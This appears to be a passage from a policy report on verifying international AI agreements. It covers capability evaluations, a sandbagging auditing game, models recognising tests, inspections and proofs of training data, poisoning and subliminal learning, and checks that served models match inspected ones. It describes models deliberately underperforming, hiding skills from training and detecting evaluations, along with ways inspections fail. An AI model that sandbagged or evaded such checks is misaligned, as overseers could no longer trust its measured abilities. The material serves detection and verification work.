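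A model that solves a task has the skill to solve it, but a model that fails may still have the skill if the tester didn't find the right tools, prompt or training to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the limit. A capability ceiling is an upper bound, so by this argument evaluations cannot establish one.

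Their main example comes from computer security. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws in one common class. A project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and procedures around it), which raised the figure to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. On the first measurement, the model would have stayed under a 20% ceiling. The Astra scores show that, two years later, testers can still greatly underestimate a model's abilities by choosing the wrong harness.

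Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators don't have to find everything the model could do, only more than an attacker would. They would need an advantage over the attacker, such as permission to fine-tune the model, and the weights would have to stay secure. Barnett and Thiergart see no such exception for a model that might act on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

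They also consider fine-tuning as a remedy. Training a model on examples of good work might force it to show what it can do, but testers can't supply examples of skills that no human has. Later experiments suggest this remedy deserves more weight than they gave it, at least for skills people can demonstrate.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of that remedy, an exercise run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three did not, though two of those had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging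 and on which tests. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for Cedar and Oak and at 50% or less for each of the others, with evidence that a referee could follow.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak, but it was also more than 90% suspicious of all three honest models, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it lost confidence about Oak and finished with two of the five correct.

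| Method | Who or what did the judging | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | People and AI agents | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | People comparing test scores | Gave a useful hint about Oak, but honest models often improved as much |
| Measuring internal activity | A trained classifier, with people interpreting it | Pointed to Cedar, failed on Oak, and reacted to harmless habits |
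| Training on one correct solution to the same test | Test scores, with people interpreting them | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models |
| Training on other tests | Test scores, with people interpreting them | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak, which did so on one test |

The AI agents that read transcripts are the closest thing in the exercise to an automated inspector, and they did badly. One reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in an honest model, partly because the model's score of 49.9% was so close to half. The human blue team also found an honest model's failures suspicious. That model was small and weak but had been padded to look larger, and the team expected more from a model of its apparent size.

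The classifier that measured internal activity did better. The blue team had trained it to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and its readings on Cedar were high across many tests. The team saw this at the time but didn't trust the method enough to act on it. Taylor and colleagues had barred the red team from training its models to defeat such measurements, a rule that a cheating developer wouldn't follow.

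Further training was the most effective method. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one worked solution by a stronger model and measured how much its score rose. It ran out of time to do this for the hacking test on which Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. Oak's real shortfall was 13 points, so the method would have exposed the sandbagging but exaggerated its size. The training also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it.

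Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, which would help an inspector enforce a limit on test scores. If the limit applies to the score after a prescribed amount of training, the inspector doesn't need to decide whether the first score was deliberately low. If a model that wasn't sandbagging gains 10 points, the gain shows only that it can reach the higher score with that training. Nobody has to accuse the developer of anything unless the higher score exceeds the limit.

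The exercise can't supply error rates for an inspector. It involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same original model. The tests also had clear right answers, while in open-ended research there may be nobody who can write an example solution. Without examples, trainers turn to reinforcement learning, which depends on the model trying good answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that models built to resist this kind of training could keep a skill hidden through it, although fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the skill. The prescribed training should therefore use examples wherever people can write them.

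### Whether models recognise a test

To sandbag only during inspections, a model must be able to tell an inspection from ordinary use. Many models can already do this fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

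Those figures show what the models can do when asked, but not that a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. The real conversations also came from public collections that may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Researchers can avoid asking the model by measuring its internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

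The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers turned test awareness up or down inside models, with effects on safety-related behaviour that varied in size and direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its own environments, but treats this as a lower bound on awareness because a model may notice a test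 without writing that down.

Dan Selsam of OpenAI, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), wrote of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take its findings on test awareness into account.

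Most of this work concerns conduct, such as whether a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. This undermines a limit on skill only if the model also scores lower when it thinks it is being checked. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for any long-term goal. A more likely threat to an agreement between rivals is a developer that trains its model to do badly on inspectors' tests, and Taylor and colleagues consider their exercise representative of that case.

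### Ceilings that could still work

Because of these problems, a rule that only requires a model to score below 20% on a test doesn't work. A model that scores 17% in one harness could score anywhere above that in another. The parties could still make a ceiling useful by agreeing on several things in advance.

If the agreement specifies a single fixed harness, both sides can reproduce the score, but the developer can deliberately build a model that does poorly in that harness. The agreement could instead list several harnesses, including the one the developer uses in its own products, and count the highest score. The list would need regular updates because better harnesses keep appearing.

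To elicit the model's abilities, the inspector would fine-tune a copy on correct solutions to tasks of the same kind, with an agreed number of examples and an agreed amount of computing, and apply the ceiling to the best result. The amount of training matters because enough of it will teach the model a skill it didn't have. For a secret model, an arrangement like the double-blind Gemini evaluation would have to let the inspector train the model inside the enclave as well as question it. The inspector would also need more time than evaluators now get. NPR reports that the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test Astra's biological skills, while at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators.

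The ceiling needs a wide margin below the level the parties fear. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, allowing for the top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval (40 hours) instead of the central figure (11.3 hours) means stopping about seven months earlier. Allowing for the reading that counts cheating as success means stopping about 18 months earlier. Developers will resist margins of that size. For percentage scores, the evidence gives no safe figure, since the jump from 5% to 100% on CyberSecEval 2 would exceed any margin.

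*Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, proposes requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if they can't. An inspector could then try to refute specific claims. For example, finding a single better harness would refute the claim that none exists.

The most reliable rules don't require anyone to prove that a model lacks a capability. An agreement could say that once any tester gets a model to perform a listed task, the developer must restrict access, tighten security or stop further training. Proving that the model can do the task then takes only one reproducible demonstration, which software can rerun and both sides can check. This makes an accusation much easier to prove, but a model that can do the task will still pass if no tester has managed to get it to. For the same reason, a low score on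 a capability test can't clear a developer suspected of forbidden research.

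## What a model was trained on: inspections and proofs of training data

If a low test score can't show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, an agreement could regulate its training data instead. It might ban pathogen protocols from the data or limit how much of it is computer code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. One is to review training data for prohibited improvements, because better data can advance AI even when chips and algorithms are restricted.

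A developer that says it followed a rule about training data is making three claims: that it used the data it declared, that it used no other data, and that the declared data contain nothing forbidden. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, an inspector could confirm that the model was trained on the declared dataset, read all of it and find no pathogen protocols, and still not know whether the developer had also trained the model on undeclared protocols.

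### The newspapers in OpenAI's data room

A copyright case provides an unusually full public record of an adversary inspecting a developer's training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The publishers' lawyers wanted to know which of their clients' articles OpenAI had used, and OpenAI offered to let them inspect the training data.

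The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) let the publishers' lawyers and experts search OpenAI's training data from a laptop in a secure room. They had to give five days' notice and come during office hours, though OpenAI had to make a reasonable effort to keep automated searches running round the clock. They couldn't bring in phones or cameras, and OpenAI could watch from outside the room. They could note file names and numbers of matches but couldn't copy the text itself. To use a passage in court, they had to save it in a special folder, and OpenAI then had seven business days to produce it or object. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) set very similar terms for Microsoft's data.

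The visitors could also ask to use extra software, but they had to supply it a week ahead and OpenAI had to approve it. An AI model that reads documents would presumably count as such software, so the inspected company would have to approve the AI inspector and run it on the company's own machines.

The news plaintiffs and OpenAI described the first three weeks of the search in a joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, and they agreed on little. The publishers had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works, but they complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. They wanted the court to order OpenAI to say which works it had used. OpenAI replied that the data was several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, and that it couldn't easily identify the publishers' content in it. It blamed the interruptions on badly formed searches by the publishers'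 experts. Around the same time, Press Gazette reported that the Times had spent at least $7.6 million on the whole case.

On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set aside for them, according to a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. Karpan's *NYT To OpenAI* (2024) reports that the publishers called it an accident and put the loss at a week's worth of results. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but there was a problem with the folder structure. The two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or only reformatted them, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024).

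The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself, and received results about nine months after OpenAI had told the court that it lacked efficient tools for such searches. This chronology comes from a motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI had already searched its datasets for their articles and concealed this, and they make a similar allegation about its records of ChatGPT conversations. The public version redacts much of the testimony behind these claims. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied in August that it had misrepresented its ability to search. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on the main dispute, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against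 New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The erasure may well have been an accident, but the inspectors had left their findings on a machine that the inspected company controlled. Rival governments would want a neutral party to keep a copy of the inspector's work. They would also want the inspector to run its own searches, since results supplied by the suspected party would be another unverified declaration.

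The publishers also had an easier task than an arms inspector would. They wanted to show that certain text was present, and a match in files that OpenAI had provided is strong evidence of that. A government trying to confirm that pathogen protocols are absent learns much less from a search with no matches. The court order left OpenAI to find the relevant data and didn't require a hash of the files or evidence that a particular model was trained on them.

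### A proof of training data, step by step

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to connect a dataset to a model. They call it a proof of training data, though they say plainly that their methods are heuristics without a guarantee. The verifier sees the developer's data, code and weights, and the developer trusts it to keep them secret. The procedure runs as follows:

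1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, joins these hashes to a random number of its own choice, and hashes the whole string. The result is called the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. It also selects some documents to hold back from training for comparison.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
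4. The developer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, checks the starting weights against it, and checks that the last checkpoint is the declared model.
6. For each segment, the verifier takes about 1% of the documents and tests whether the model memorised them at the right moment. It also looks for unusual jumps in the weights and in the model's performance on the documents held back.
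7. The verifier repeats the training of any suspicious segments, plus a few chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

The seed stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model to fake a training record. Otherwise, the developer could choose starting weights close to the final ones, or craft documents that push the weights towards them step by step. Because the seed depends on the data, changing one letter in one document changes the whole order of the documents and the starting weights. The developer must therefore fix the data before it knows the weights at any step, so it can't tailor documents to them.

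The memorisation test relies on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token of a text. Choi and colleagues define how well weights *W* have memorised a document *d* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on the held-back documents − loss on *d*.

They found that *M* jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document and then gradually fades. So the verifier samples documents from a segment and computes how much *M* changed for each one across that segment. If the model hadn't trained on them during that segment, about half would show a change above the median for the whole dataset. The probability that 70 or more out of 100 would do so by chance would then be about 1 in 25,000.

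These tests require little compute. They take four loss calculations per sampled document, each using about a third of the compute of a training step, so testing a 1% sample takes 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the compute used in the original run. Repeating segments of the training requires more. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues divided the training of a small GPT-2 model into 18 segments, so repeating one would add almost 6%.

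Software can do all of this, without an AI model to judge anything. The experiments covered four ways to cheat.

| Cheat | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, whose early data stay hidden | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out that jump | No sign that the model had memorised the declared data |
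| Leaving data out | Skips part of the declared data | Too few documents with the expected jump, even when only 5% were missing |
| Adding data | Trains on undeclared text as well | Weights that moved too far, and a different result when the verifier repeated the segment |

Adding data is the form of cheating that matters most for a ban, and the memorisation test can't detect it because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't have. Repeating the training did expose additions of 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, within a single segment, but the verifier has to repeat the right segment. If a developer tampers with ten segments out of 100 and the verifier repeats five at random, it has about a 42% chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. If the developer tampers with only one segment, the chance is 5%. Unusual changes in the weights may help the verifier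 find the right segment, but a developer can prevent them by leaving out as much text as it adds.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). The developer in the opening example, who replaced one token in a thousand with pathogen protocols, would probably go undetected too, because that share is one-fiftieth of the smallest addition they tested.

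The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training, and nobody can hash that data in advance. This gap has become serious as developers have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

### Why training doesn't repeat exactly

Repeating a segment of training usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights. If it did, repetition would be a much more precise test. The weights differ because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. Each update starts from the weights left by the last one, so tiny differences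 can grow.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the hash of a checkpoint cannot show whether the declared procedure produced it. A verifier that repeats the procedure will get a different hash even if the developer was honest, so it has to measure how far apart the two sets of weights are and decide how much difference to allow.

Suppose a segment of training moves the weights by 10 units, and honest repetitions of it end up about 0.5 units apart, or 5% of that distance. A tolerance of 4% would lead to accusations against honest developers, while a tolerance of 20% would let a cheat hide any change smaller than 2 units.

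Researchers have removed this noise for small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculated at higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded which way it rounded those close to a rounding boundary. A second party could then exactly reproduce the training of a small GPT-2 model on a different type of chip. If this worked for the largest models, a verifier could detect even one undeclared document by repeating the segment of training that used it, but would still have to pick the right segment.

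### Recording the data during training

A neutral party can also record the training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which the developer submits data, a model and settings to an outside platform. The platform runs the training, computes hashes of all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Nobody has to repeat the run to check which files it used, because the platform recorded them.

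The prototype limits developers to simple classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, and it accepts no custom code, since such code could falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues compare it with systems that use secure hardware instead, including AICert, which ties hashes of the data and settings to the finished weights but supports fine-tuning only in a fixed software package. Frontier developers constantly change their training code, so these restrictions would be hard for them to accept.

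A signed record supports the claim that the developer used the declared data, and no other data, in that run. It doesn't show what the files contain, so the platform would sign the record even if they contained pathogen protocols. Code and data can also be designed to fool a partial repeat of the training, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

### Guessing the data from the finished model

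If a developer refuses to hand over its data and checkpoints, an inspector could try membership inference, which guesses whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. This resembles the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, but the inspector lacks the checkpoints from just before and after the model saw the text and must rely on whatever trace remains at the end of training.

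That trace is usually faint. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was publicly known. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing, partly because the models had seen a vast amount of text and each piece only about once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) used a method that trains many comparison models and needs much more computing power. It worked better, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where guessing would score 0.5.

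Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An accuser has to know how often the method would flag a text the model never saw, and measuring that properly would require retraining the model without the text. Researchers often use texts written after the model's training ended as a substitute. But these texts differ from older ones in subject and wording, so a method can seem to work just by telling old text from new.

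Two kinds of evidence from a finished model are stronger. One is long verbatim reproduction of a text, which the Times attached to its original complaint. The other is a high probability assigned to a random string that was planted in a document before anyone trained on it. A model that never trained on the string would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of assigning it a higher probability than all of 999 random strings that nobody published. An inspector could plant such strings in a forbidden dataset that it expects a cheat to obtain. Neither method can show that a model did not train on something.

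### Sampling what the developer hands over

Once an inspector has a dataset and good reason to believe it is the right one, it still has to find out what the data contains. How much of the data it must read depends heavily on the rule it is checking.

Suppose an agreement caps computer code at 5% of the documents. The inspector draws 10,000 at random and finds that 5% are code. By the formula given earlier for test scores, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either way. The interval is about this wide whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. If 6% of a developer's documents were code, a sample of this size would almost certainly show more than 5%.

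The rule has to specify what it counts, such as documents or tokens, though. If 4% of the documents are code files and each is twice as long as the average other document, code makes up almost 8% of the tokens.

Finding rare documents takes far more reading. Suppose a billion documents include 250 forbidden ones. The chance that *n* random draws miss all of them is about

(1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ.

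The chance that the sample contains no forbidden documents falls to 5% when the sample size *n* reaches about 12 million. Even then, the sample would contain only three forbidden documents on average, and the inspector has to recognise at least one. If each document is 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, one person would need roughly 300 working years to read the sample.

An AI model could read the 12-billion-token sample cheaply. At $0.10 per million tokens, Google's launch price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite input in 2025, reading it would cost $1,200, plus a little for instructions and answers. At fifty times that price, it would cost $60,000. Reading all one billion documents would cost $100,000 at the lower price or $5 million at the higher one. Many parties to an international agreement could afford that, so the cost of reading is no longer a good reason to rely on a sample.

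False alarms become the main difficulty. If the model wrongly flags one permitted document in 10,000, reading everything will produce about 100,000 false flags and at most 250 correct ones. People would need about four working years to check them at five minutes each. A stronger model could check them first for about $500 at the higher price, leaving the hard cases to people. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes and a cheat can't practice evading copies of both.

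Ordinary software remains better at finding exact copies of known material. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public set of about five billion image samples, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. An inspector sampling at random would have had to check about 15 million images for a 95% chance of finding one instance. The investigators narrowed the search with a classifier and compared images with fingerprints of known abuse material, so nobody had to look at most of the collection. Like any fixed scan, this comparison can't detect new material.

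### When 250 documents matter

An experiment published in October 2025 suggests that even 250 documents in a billion can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

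A percentage limit would therefore be a poor defence against planted behaviour, because the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The 1% samples usually taken in Choi and colleagues' protocol would include only two or three of them, far too few to affect its statistics. Auditors who already suspect that a model has a hidden aim can search the training data for its source, but an inspector who reads the data before any suspicion arises may not know what to look for.

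However, producing gibberish after a trigger is a very simple behaviour, and a model probably needs much more material to learn a skill such as designing a pathogen. So an inspector checking compliance with a ban on dangerous knowledge may not need to find the last 250 documents.

### Data that look innocent

Reading every document still wouldn't be enough, because harmless-looking text can change a model, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. They made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format and trained a copy of the original model only on the remaining sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

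The same method passed on harmful tendencies from a model that had been made to misbehave, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. They also failed to find the traits in the data, including when they asked an AI model to classify them. An automated inspector would have little evidence to use, because the numbers have no meaning that a reader could recognise.

The effect appeared when the model that wrote the numbers and the model that learned from them shared the same origin, and it generally disappeared when they came from different families. The main experiments concerned preferences and conduct rather than skills. Skills can pass this way in principle, since in a separate demonstration a small image-recognition network learned to read handwritten digits from outputs that had nothing to do with digits. But that task is far simpler than passing on expertise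 in virology through lists of numbers.

A rule that covers only the content of training data would leave this route open. The declaration should also state which model generated any synthetic data, and the inspector should look most closely at data from a close relative of the model being trained. The inspector would then have to examine that earlier model too, and confirm that the developer had shown it the right one.

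## Whether the model in use is the model that was inspected

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking. Meta mentioned this version in its announcement but didn't release it. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they revised their rules.

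A developer bound by an agreement could give the inspector one model to test and secretly serve another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on its customers.

### Comparing files, and what the files leave out

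The check is easy when the inspector holds a commitment to the weights it tested and can compare the file on the developer's serving machine against it. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ordinary software on a machine that reads two gigabytes a second could check it in about 12 minutes. If Meta had published a hash of the weights that people voted on, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have discovered that the released weights were different.

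A matching file on the disk doesn't prove that the machine uses that file to answer users. An enclave that reports the hash of what it has loaded would provide better evidence. But the answers also depend on parts of the service other than the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus list prompt templates, filters, compression tools and document collections among these parts, and a developer can change most of them without changing the weights.

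| Part of the service | Hash of the weights | How a change could matter |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's question) | Stays the same | After the inspection, the developer deletes an instruction to refuse hacking requests |
| Routing (software that picks a model for each request) | Stays the same | Some requests go to a model that nobody inspected |
| Compression (storing each weight in fewer bits) | Changes, even if the developer is honest | The compressed model may behave differently |
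| Safety filter (a separate program that blocks questions or answers) | Stays the same | The developer switches it off for chosen customers |

The inspector could also hash the system prompt, the routing code and the filter. But developers revise these often, and each revision would produce a mismatch that somebody has to assess. An AI inspector could read each change and pick out those that affect an agreed rule.

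Providers often compress models to save memory, storing weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. These models need a different check: an inspector could compress the approved weights with the declared tool and confirm that the result has the same hash as the file in use. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites work by Liu and Tsai, who tested whether compressed files in a public collection could be reproduced bit for bit from the publishers' originals. It also cites experiments in which compression triggered malicious behaviour, so the inspector should run its safety tests on the compressed model too.

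### Identifying a model from its answers

An outsider who can't see the files can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a method for anyone who has a trustworthy reference copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and to the suspect service, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are. Two answers count as more similar if they have the same token in more positions. Write *R* for the reference, *S* for the service, and *s*(*R*, *S*) for the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. The distance between the two sources is then

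*D* = *s*(*R*, *R*) + *s*(*S*, *S*) − 2*s*(*R*, *S*).

Suppose the reference's answers have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another, the service's answers 0.44, and answers from different sources 0.39. Then *D* is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.39, or 0.06. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, repeating the process perhaps a thousand times. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of these values, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

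With 25 prompts and 250 answers from each side, the test detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected 75% of switches between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the model had trained on code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An inspector could use the test to look for unannounced post-training.

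Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four Llama models. Each test cost at most a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the answers from one differed from those of the Llama model Perplexity claimed to serve about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.

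A failure in this audit meant that the answers differed. A regulator would need to know whether the cause was a substituted model, compression, a watermark or a faulty setting.

### Hosted models in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 results describe services that have since changed, and later checks found that the method can report a substitution when none occurred. Honest companies add their own system prompts and choose their own sampling settings, and both change the wording of answers. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time when an honest provider added a system prompt.

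One proposed test looks at a model's actions instead of its words. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. The choices across 20 such situations, with 50 attempts each, form a profile of the model. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and its false-alarm rate was 7% when system prompts were added. However, most of the models were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

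The alternative is to allow for every legitimate setting when choosing the threshold for an alarm, but this makes violations harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. With the threshold adjusted in this way, Model Equality Testing detected none of the simulated violations with 200 requests. The company's own method scores how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then corrects for any shift that affects all the answers and counts those that remain very unlikely. On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

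The method caught at least 69% of cheats in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary settings. The method never detected this substitute when 10% of requests went to it, and caught it only 7% of the time when 25% did. That failure would worry an arms inspector because a developer under suspicion would have easy access to its own previous release.

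The inspector's choice of prompts also matters. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind of prompt revealed a switch to 4-bit weights in 42% of answers, and another in 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. If a provider used 4-bit weights for a tenth of its requests, about 4.2% of answers to the better prompt would reveal it. The paper estimates that an inspector would need about 72 queries to detect the switch.

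Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resold access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and found the services' addresses in 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers. A program that identifies models by their answers to set questions matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to something other than the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

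The count of 11 probably includes some errors. The program labeled one endpoint GPT-5 though it was sold as GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would lose money by substituting the more expensive model. On six test endpoints whose real models Zhang and colleagues knew, the program falsely reported a substitution 3% of the time and missed 5% of real substitutions.

A model that matched could still perform much worse than the original. The program identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with almost 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. An inspector that relied on the match alone would assume that the original's test results still applied.

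### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

An inspector with access to the weights can check individual answers by replaying them. In Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues' *DiFR* (2025), a verifier feeds the question and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have produced the same token at each step.

Rounding prevents an exact match, as it does when a verifier repeats training. While a model is serving users, the order in which the machine adds numbers also depends on how many requests it is processing together. Some large models also send each token through only a few of their internal parts, and other people's requests can affect which ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same question, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

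Random sampling adds variation, but the verifier can reproduce it. Many systems give every possible next token a score, add a random number to each score, and choose the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed. If the provider reveals the seed, the verifier can add the same numbers, and in the experiments it then chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Where the choices differ, the method measures the gap

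*δ* = (highest total in the verifier's calculation) − (total for the provider's token).

Suppose the verifier's highest-scoring token has a total of 7.31 and the provider's token has 7.29. The gap is 0.02, and a rounding difference could easily reverse the order. If the provider's token had a total of only 4.1, the gap would be about 3.2, which rounding would rarely produce. The method caps very large gaps and averages the result over many tokens.

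The following AUROC scores are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs on different types of chip. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Deviation from the declared setup | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
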